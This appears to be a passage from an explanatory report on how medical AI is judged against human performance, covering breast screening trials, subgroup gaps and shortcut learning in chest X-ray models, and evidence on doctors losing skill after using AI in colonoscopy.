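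The AI arrangement failed on recalls, but it led to about seven more recalls for each additional cancer found, which is close to the existing service's rate of between seven and eight women recalled per cancer. A programme that accepts the existing trade-off has little reason to reject the new one, but a parity rule that requires a pass on every outcome would reject it.

The British study of Google's AI working alone compared it with a single human reader, a weaker standard than two. The AI found more cancers than that reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold for flagging a case. A parity result from stored images may therefore not hold at a new site without adjustment.

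Warren and colleagues show that much of the AI's advantage can disappear when people have the final say. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%, because the arbitrators overruled most of the AI's correct calls. They sometimes had good reason, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women with cancer whom it had rightly flagged and they had cleared. Arbitration also removed many false alarms. The final results with the AI were on par with those of two human readers, although the AI had detected considerably more early cancers than they had.

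### Margins and comparators in practice

Converted to cancers per 100,000 women, MASAI's margin of 20% is the strictest of the three, PRAIM's 10% is in the middle, and the 5% in the study by Warren and colleagues is the loosest. The percentages rank them in the opposite order because they apply to different quantities.

| | Margin | Cancers per 100,000 women that the margin allows |
|---|---|---|
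| MASAI | 20% more interval cancers | 35 more interval cancers |
| PRAIM | 10% fewer cancers found | 57 fewer found at screening |
| Warren and colleagues | 5 percentage points of sensitivity | 79 fewer found at screening |

An interval cancer is worse than a cancer that screening finds one round late, so the last column does not rank the margins by harm. The results in PRAIM and the British study were also far better than their margins required. Still, a regulator who compared only the percentages would misjudge how poor a result each study's margin allowed.

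MASAI's margin is also looser than it looks. Some interval cancers were invisible at screening, so no reader could have caught them. These occur at about the same rate in both groups, which pulls the ratio of the groups' interval cancer rates towards 1. If half of all interval cancers were invisible at screening, a 20% rise overall would mean a 40% rise in those that better reading could have caught.

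Parity also depends on how well the comparator performs. If overworked radiologists had let the control group's interval cancer rate rise to 3 per 1,000, an AI group with the same rate would have passed in a large enough trial, even though that is almost twice the rate in MASAI's actual AI group. MASAI's comparator seems respectable, since Miranda Gómez describes its radiologists as moderately to highly experienced. He adds that the results may not carry over to less experienced radiologists, or to other AI systems and mammography machines.

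The human standard varies widely between countries. Under standard double reading, about 2.0% of women were recalled in Sweden, 3.8% in Germany and 4.8% in Spain. An AI that recalled 4.5% would meet the human standard in Spain but would recall more than twice as many women as radiologists do in Sweden. Two of the American radiologists Hall interviewed pointed out that usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram in the United States. A fixed minimum, as in retinal screening, would prevent AI from being held to a low standard where the local service is weak.

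### Decline through successive tests

The comparator can also get worse from one trial to the next, a problem that statisticians who work on drug trials call biocreep. Suppose a programme adopts an AI system that passed against two radiologists, then tests each new system against the last one with the same 20% margin. If each system is as much worse as the margin allows, the rate of interval cancers rises from 1.76 per 1,000 women, the rate in MASAI's control group, to 2.11, 2.53, 3.04, 3.65 and finally 4.38. After five steps, the rate is about 2.5 times the original, although every system passed its test.

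A decline that steep is very unlikely, because a system whose true rate is exactly at the margin would rarely pass even one of these tests. Small losses are a more realistic danger. If five systems in a row each had an interval cancer rate 5% higher than the last, the rate would rise by 28% overall. Even in a trial ten times the size of MASAI, a system whose true rate was 5% higher would pass about four times in five.

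The evidence from breast screening so far does not show a decline in performance between software versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share barely changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. PRAIM's result, however, is an average over several versions, because the maker updated the product ten times and the underlying AI models three times during the study's 20 months.

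The obvious protection is to compare every new system with the original standard of two unaided radiologists. This is harder once a programme has stopped double reading without AI, and radiologists who are used to AI may read differently without it. A programme could keep a small random share of women on standard double reading, or test each version on the same stored mammograms with known outcomes. Tests on stored mammograms have the drawbacks of reader studies, but they work well for checking whether one version of an AI is worse than another.

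### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman may then have surgery, radiotherapy or drugs for no benefit. A parity test tends to count these detections as successes because the reference standard is usually a biopsy, which confirms that the cells are cancerous but cannot show whether they would have caused harm if left undetected. An AI that finds more harmless cancers therefore scores higher on detection rate and sensitivity.

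Most of MASAI's rise in sensitivity came from the additional 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, and that part of the rise would have appeared even if all of those cancers were harmless. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. With the same drop in interval cancers but no additional cancers at screening, the AI group's sensitivity would have been only about 76%. The AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so the rest of the additional cancers would either have turned up later or never have mattered.

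Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening in London, raised this concern about MASAI's interim results in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography*. He pointed to a rise in ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and often never become invasive. He also wanted to see the cancers broken down by grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look and how fast they are likely to grow. A similar mix of grades in both groups would have lessened his concern.

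The MASAI researchers followed the women and counted interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues concluded from the results that programmes could consider adopting AI-supported reading. The European panel was also reassured, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Early detection of dangerous cancers would produce this pattern, but so could detection of slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble.

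PRAIM, which studied a different programme, provides the breakdown by grade that Duffy asked for, and the results are less reassuring. With AI, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, accounting for more than half of the additional cancers. Detection of the lowest-grade invasive cancers rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000, while detection of the highest-grade fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The fall in high-grade cancers was only just statistically significant, and because the study compared so many categories, it could easily be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis. They suggest that some of the DCIS would otherwise have become invasive cancer by the next screening round, and they plan two to three years of follow-up to find out.

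Other findings suggest that AI detects some cancers earlier. Most of the additional cancers in GEMINI were invasive and high-grade, though there were only 11 of them, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the first reader and the AI together flagged 34% of the cancers that radiologists found at the next screening round three years later, compared with 12.8% for two human readers. AI therefore flags at least some cancers that screening would otherwise have found later, although some of those may have been harmless too.

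As Sánchez notes, none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome. The trial also covered only one round of screening. England launched a larger trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The next screening round for the women in MASAI could help distinguish between the two explanations, if both groups get the same kind of reading. If AI-supported reading mostly found dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have noticeably fewer cancers at that round than the control group. If the numbers are about the same, many of the additional cancers were probably harmless.

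## Chest X-rays: equal average accuracy with worse results for some patients

Suppose 10,000 people have a disease that shows up on chest X-rays, and 500 of them have a rare form of it. Radiologists miss 10% of cases of each form. An AI misses 8% of the common form and 48% of the rare one.

| | Patients | Radiologists miss | AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | 9,500 | 950 | 760 |
| Rare form | 500 | 50 | 240 |
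| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Radiologists and the AI each miss 1,000 people, so the AI meets a human-parity criterion. But a patient with the rare form is almost five times as likely to go undiagnosed if the AI reads the X-ray. If the rare form is also more dangerous, switching to the AI would do considerable harm without changing the overall miss rate. Comparing overall rates, as MASAI did for its main outcome, cannot reveal a gap like this.

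Researchers have looked for such gaps particularly in chest X-rays because several hospitals have released large collections labeled with diagnoses. Some collections also record patients' sex, age, race and insurance.

### Treated and untreated patients

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This means the model ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung as less suspicious than one without about 6% of the time if the patient with the collapsed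 lung had a drain, and 23% of the time if not.

The model had apparently learned to identify collapsed lungs by the drain used to treat them. It was therefore least reliable for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless with it. The overall score didn't reflect this problem because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a drain.

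The study did not test human readers, and untreated cases may be harder for people too. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, did poorly on collapsed lungs without drains whatever their size, so the small size of untreated collapses does not fully explain the gap. In a separate set of patients, CheXNet did worse than the combined judgement of trainee doctors from outside radiology.

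Developers can correct this failure once they know about it. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, researchers marked the edge of the collapsed lung in some of the training images. Their model reached an AUC of 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for models trained only on public data without such marks, and it relied much less on drains. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product at a Tokyo hospital and found no sign of the problem. Of the collapsed lungs the product detected, 45% had a drain, compared with 42% of those it missed.

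### Recognising the hospital

A model can also use clues about where an X-ray comes from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On new X-rays from both hospitals together, the model had an AUC of 0.931. On each hospital's X-rays separately, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

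The pooled figure is higher because most of the pairs used to calculate it combine a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free X-ray from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861. A second model that the team trained identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays.

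To test this explanation, the researchers built training samples in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The model's results improved at those two hospitals but not at a third, in Indiana. A radiologist who judges only the lungs would not benefit from the difference in pneumonia rates. If a regulator had compared the model with such a radiologist on the pooled X-rays, the model might have reached parity by using that difference, which doesn't help patients at either hospital.

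In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found shortcuts of this kind in AI for detecting COVID-19. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model typical of those in dozens of studies, audited hundreds of variations, and saw performance drop on X-rays from new sources. One of the researchers told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was likely rare or nonexistent, so the shortcuts probably did little direct harm.

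Careful curation can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which images were COVID-19 cases in a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But performance still varies between hospitals. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found this variation in a commercial product in 2026, and recommends that each hospital test the product locally before using it.

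### Gaps by sex, race, age and insurance

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections with about 700,000 X-rays in all. They measured how often each model classified an ill patient's X-ray as "no finding". In the collection that records race and insurance, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. In one of the other collections, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, although that collection had few older patients.

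The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. This suggests that the models were more likely to label these patients healthy, and were not simply less accurate on them.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Each model scores X-rays and flags those above a threshold. If both sick and healthy patients in one group get lower scores than those in other groups, a single threshold will miss more of that group's disease and raise fewer false alarms, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group.

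None of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either of two US hospitals. But at one hospital, 107 of them had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the condition. Among patients under 40 there, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients'. It detected 50% of the disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

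The gaps in missed disease are less certain than the gaps in false alarms. No racial difference in sensitivity was statistically significant at either hospital, probably because far fewer X-rays show a given condition than lack it. The AUC results don't prove equality either, because a gap at the first hospital typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

Some published gaps may be artefacts. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the models had a significant racial difference in AUC, but the difference disappeared when they compared patients within each hospital. They also shuffled race labels among patients at random, so that any racial difference would be due to chance. When they then counted every X-ray as if it came from a different person, about half of the tests still found a significant difference.

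Training on racially balanced data did not shrink the gaps, so Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals first examine the threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected to separate thresholds because the hospital would need to know each patient's group, and race has no clear boundaries. There would also be many groups. Two sexes, four racial groups, four age bands and three kinds of insurance make 96 combinations, many with too few patients to set a threshold reliably.

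If a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model mathematically cannot give both groups the same miss rate, false alarm rate and share of all-clears that are wrong. In the data of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, women and younger patients tended to have a higher miss rate but a smaller share of wrong all-clears. Someone therefore has to decide which error matters most before asking whether a model treats groups equally.

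### Human and AI gaps on the same patients

Unlike these demographic studies, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's gaps with those of radiologists. It tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without any disease labels. The model and three radiologists read the same 666 X-rays from Stanford, with other radiologists' readings as the reference standard.

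On average, the model did about as well as the radiologists or better, so it would have passed an ordinary parity test. Its AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lung. But when Yang and colleagues compared miss rates between women and men, old and young, and Black and white patients, the model's gaps were larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions. The difference was largest between Black women and white men.

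The paper reports extremely small P values for these results, down to about 10⁻²⁰⁶, but they overstate the evidence. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the model's results with 1,000 of the radiologists'. Drawing more resamples would make the P values smaller still without adding any patients. If Yang and colleagues calculated them this way, the P values for an enlarged mediastinum mean that the model had the larger gap in about 76% of pairs of resamples for race, and in about 90% for Black women and white men, which is moderate evidence that the model's gap is larger.

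The number of patients was also small. In the full Stanford collection, 5.4% of X-rays are of Black patients. If the test set has the same make-up, it contains about 36 X-rays of Black patients, perhaps 15 of them women, and only X-rays that show the disease count towards a miss rate. The evidence on sex and age is stronger because Yang and colleagues also report larger gaps for the model in a Vietnamese collection of 5,323 X-rays, which has no data on race.

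The reference standard may understate the radiologists' gaps between patient groups. If radiologists in general tend to overlook a certain sign in women, the reference standard will omit it too, and those misses won't be counted as errors. The model's gaps depend on its threshold, which Yang and colleagues set to give the best overall balance between misses and false alarms, and another threshold might have narrowed them.

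Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell patients' demographics from the X-ray alone. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than chance at recognising race. This ability does not prove that the model uses race in its diagnoses. When the researchers added the patient's demographic group to the question they gave the model, the gaps narrowed for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

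The British study of Google's breast screening AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, came closer to a proper subgroup parity test. It also compared the AI with the first human reader within each group of women, using a preset margin of 5 percentage points. The AI failed this test on sensitivity in only two groups. In the most deprived tenth of areas, its sensitivity was 7 points higher than the human reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, equivalent to missing one more cancer out of 21. Both groups had so few cancers that these results provide little evidence about whether the AI is worse for these women.

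Two other 2026 papers on chest X-rays reached different conclusions, and neither compared its AI with radiologists. *DUCX* (2026) found persistent gaps between patient groups in AI agents that use several X-ray tools, whichever of five language models controlled them. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant gaps in a model that writes X-ray reports, and took this as a sign of equitable performance. But among women, the model's average quality score was 1.13 for white patients and 0.92 for others, so the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

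### Human readers are biased too

A common reply to findings like these is that doctors also treat some patients worse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose women, Black patients and poorer patients in several areas of medicine. If the AI's gaps are no larger than the doctors', rejecting it for bias would leave patients with care that is just as unequal.

There is little evidence on X-ray reading in particular. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that eight radiologists reading X-rays from 500 patients did not disagree noticeably more about any one group. *Radiological Findings of Chest X-Rays During the Hajj Seasons 1444–1445 H/2023–2024 G* found that the odds of disagreement were 1.59 times as high for women's X-rays as for men's, but did not establish which readers were right. Neither result shows whether radiologists miss more disease in some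 groups than in others.

The reply also assumes that the AI's bias replaces the doctors' bias, but the AI's bias may add to it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took their diagnoses from written radiology reports. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some Black patients, the model would have learned to call similar patients healthy, and the evaluation would have counted those errors as correct. Checking against a more accurate test avoids this, as Nakamura and colleagues did with CT scans, which show a collapsed lung much more clearly than X-rays do.

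Human bias is a reason to be wary of using humans as the standard. Suppose 900 patients with a disease belong to group A and 100 to group B, and doctors miss the disease in 10% of group A and 30% of group B. An AI that misses it in 13% of each group would cut the missed cases in B from 30 to 13, but it would miss 130 cases in total to the doctors' 120, and so fail a test of overall parity. An AI that copied the doctors' error rates would pass the test, both overall and in each group.

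### Ways to protect small groups

A regulator could require parity in every subgroup. For a trial in which the AI and radiologists read separate groups of patients, the number of patients with the disease needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2e(1-e)}{\Delta^2}$$

where *e* is the miss rate, assumed to be the same for both, and Δ is the non-inferiority margin. The 0.84 gives an AI that is exactly as good as the radiologists an 80% chance of passing. The table applies this to the rare form from the start of the section, with a miss rate of 10%. It assumes that one case in 20 is of the rare form and that 1% of the people examined have the disease.

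| Margin | Rare cases per arm | All cases per arm | People examined per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,530 | 70,600 | 7.1 million |
| 5 points | 565 | 11,300 | 1.1 million |
| 10 points | 141 | 2,820 | 282,000 |

The widest of these margins would let the AI miss twice as many rare cases as radiologists do. Fewer rare cases are needed if the AI and the radiologists read the same X-rays. If half of the cases each misses are also missed by the other, about 2,000 rare cases in total would be enough for a margin of 2 points. Researchers can also collect rare cases from hospital archives, but this has the same drawbacks as reader studies.

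Testing more groups makes it harder to pass every test. If an AI equals radiologists in ten separate groups, each large enough to give it an 80% chance of passing, it would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about twice as many patients in each group.

Large failures are much easier to detect. With 50 rare cases in each arm, the AI in the opening example would miss about 24 and the radiologists about 5. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about 22 to 54 percentage points, so the AI would clearly be worse. A regulator could set a tight margin overall and much wider ones for a short list of dangerous subgroups. This would catch failures like the one with chest drains but miss smaller gaps.

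Another option is to cap the miss rate in every group, for example at 15%. In the example with groups A and B, this rule would accept the AI that misses 13% of cases in both and reject one that copies the doctors. It also needs fewer patients because there is no human arm. If the true miss rate is 10%, about 280 cases per group are enough, compared with 565 in each of two arms for a 5-point margin. However, some groups are harder for everyone to diagnose, and a fixed limit could reject an AI that does better than doctors on them. With many small groups, chance alone will also make the worst one look worse than it is.

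Weighting errors by severity accounts for harm more directly. If missing the rare form does five times as much harm as missing the common one, the radiologists' misses in the opening example count as 950 + 5 × 50 = 1,200 and the AI's as 760 + 5 × 240 = 1,960. If missing the rare form does only half as much harm, the AI's total is lower, at 880 compared with 975 for the radiologists.

In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the AI found 61.0% of collapsed lungs and three senior intensive care doctors found 65.6%. For collapses larger than 35 mm, which are more likely to need a drain, the AI found 97.4% and the doctors 94.4%. The AI might therefore score higher than the doctors if large collapses were given enough weight. The difference on large collapses could easily be due to chance, and the doctors read selections of X-rays with extra cases, so the study doesn't settle which is better.

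All three rules protect only the groups recorded in the data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks by sex, age or race miss failures caused by features of the image itself. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), training methods that aim to improve results for the worst-off group have the same limitation, because they usually require labels showing which patients belong to it.

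Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically, using software to cluster X-rays that the model represented similarly. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of patients in a high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error one. For bone X-rays, the clusters did not usefully separate the hidden groups. Even when the method works, a radiologist has to look at the images and work out what the patients in the high-error cluster have in common.

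## Colonoscopy: what happens to the human standard when doctors rely on AI

Working with AI may change doctors' own performance, which would also change the standard that a human-parity criterion sets. Researchers have looked for this change in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Removing adenomas early prevents some cancers.

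The usual measure of how well a doctor finds adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. It also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas. But hospitals take the rate seriously because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later.

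### How AI marks polyps

A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and adenomas are one kind. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. An AI device receives the camera's picture and draws a green box on the doctor's screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether to remove it. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, some because they never appear on the screen and others because the doctor doesn't recognise them. The boxes help only with those that appear on the screen.

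*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial published in 2026, found no benefit among highly experienced doctors.

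*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee et al., 2026), a much larger study, covered more than 334,000 examinations at American hospitals for military veterans and found a clear gain. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites that received AI, while it fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that had not yet received it.

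Most of the extra adenomas that AI helps doctors find are very small. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study used past records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

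| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. However, doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI during those months, and other things changed at the same time.

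The biggest change was in the patients. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients off their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if doctors looked just as carefully. The median age fell from 62 to 59, but this can't explain much of the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so shifting 5% of all patients from the older group to the younger would lower the overall rate by only about 1 percentage point. The share of men also rose, which should have increased detection. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, the estimated effect of AI barely changed.

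That leaves differences the researchers didn't record, and the result with the AI on suggests there may have been some. This AI product had raised detection by about 20% in an earlier trial. The same gain on the old rate of 28.4% would give about 34%, but the doctors reached only 25.3% with the AI on. A 20% gain on 22.4% would give about 27%, which is much closer. So something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. Either healthier patients or doctors who had become less attentive in general would have that effect.

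Zhou notes that the study also lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Without it, nobody can tell whether the doctors were hurrying. Budzyń and colleagues themselves raise another possible explanation, regression to the mean, in which a doctor or centre whose rate was high partly by luck tends to do worse next time. This might explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it does not readily explain the overall fall, because the researchers did not pick the centres for their high rates.

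The fall may also matter less for patients than it appears. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six), although these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept that using AI may change how doctors work but argue that the change is not necessarily bad. They say that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. If the Polish doctors did this, their adenoma detection rate was still no higher with AI than before AI was introduced. Three of the study's authors, replying to this and other letters, described their work as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

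### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
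|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

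Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 mm. If AI mainly makes doctors careless about tiny growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland might suggest, it would have missed much of the effect.

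*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a Japanese study of a situation closer to the Polish one. The hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Over three years, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high rates. Doctors could have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a modest loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) adds that the study team included developers of the AI.

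Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large, permanent loss of skill. They don't show whether doctors who use AI on some days look less carefully on the days without it.

### Which doctors should set the standard?

Suppose a new AI inspects the bowel by itself and finds adenomas in 26% of patients like those in Poland. If we take the Polish rates as exact, whether the AI reaches parity depends on which doctors it has to match.

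| Baseline | Rate | AI that detects 26% | What the baseline rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors before AI | 28.4% | Fails | Matching the skill that doctors had before AI |
| Doctors today, AI off | 22.4% | Passes | Beating doctors whom earlier AI may have weakened |
| Doctors today, AI on | 25.3% | Passes | Improving on the care patients now get |

Using doctors' current unaided performance as the baseline creates an awkward incentive, because if a company's first product makes doctors less attentive, its second product faces an easier test. Unlike the decline through successive trials in breast screening, this drift makes the unaided doctors themselves worse, so going back to comparing new products with them doesn't protect against it.

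Baseline drift could also affect how researchers judge the AI that doctors already use. In Poland, detection with the AI on was 3 points higher than with it off but 3 points lower than before the AI arrived, so whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerated AI's benefits because doctors in the control group were also using AI on other patients. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking each trial's design. The veterans' study provides a partial check because its comparison sites had not received the devices. Detection improved by about 5 points more at the AI sites than at the comparison sites. A decline in the control doctors' unaided skills cannot explain that gain, though it might explain part of the larger 8-point gain in the pooled trials.

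A historical baseline avoids these problems but has others. The patients, cameras and bowel preparation may all have changed since, and hospitals may not have recorded the data a fair comparison needs, such as the withdrawal times missing in Poland. The older the baseline, the less it reflects the choice a hospital faces, because the hospital can only employ doctors with the skills they have now, which may differ from those they had in 2021.

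The human standard can also rise. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the veterans' health service has now bought AI for all its sites. If its doctors now find adenomas in about 55% of examinations, a new AI that works alone and finds them in 53% would do better than unaided doctors did a few years ago, but worse than doctors using AI do today. It makes sense for those hospitals to reject the new AI, because detection would get worse. But if a hospital that can't afford AI for its doctors also rejects it, patients could be left with unaided doctors who find fewer adenomas.

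A rising baseline is useful only if the detection rate still predicts how much cancer doctors prevent. Doctors with high detection rates may prevent more cancer because they inspect the whole bowel carefully, but an AI that points out tiny adenomas can raise the rate without making doctors more careful. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, warn that the rate could then stop predicting cancer. A new system might have to match a higher detection rate even though the increase saves no additional lives.

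For a decision about replacing doctors, the most relevant comparison is with the care patients would otherwise receive, which increasingly comes from doctors using AI. The historical baseline is better for judging whether introducing AI was a good idea. A regulator could also add a fixed minimum, as in retinal screening. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an international minimum of 25% for the adenoma detection rate, which the Polish doctors met before AI was introduced and missed afterwards when working without it. But any fixed minimum has to suit the patients, and 25% would be far too low for the veterans' hospitals, where most patients are men and doctors found adenomas in half of examinations without AI.

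### Lost skill, skill never learned and misplaced trust

Using AI can make doctors less reliable in three ways. They may lose a skill, never learn it, or accept wrong advice from the AI, which researchers call automation bias.

Lower attention is at least as plausible an explanation for the Polish result as loss of skill, which is the usual one. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and it would be odd for them to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Attention may be easier to restore than skill, and the Norwegian results fit with that.

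Trainees are more at risk of failing to develop skills than of losing them, but the evidence from colonoscopy is mildly encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 examinations without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two naturally careful people in the AI group could produce the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did much better with AI but kept no significant gain once it was removed. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

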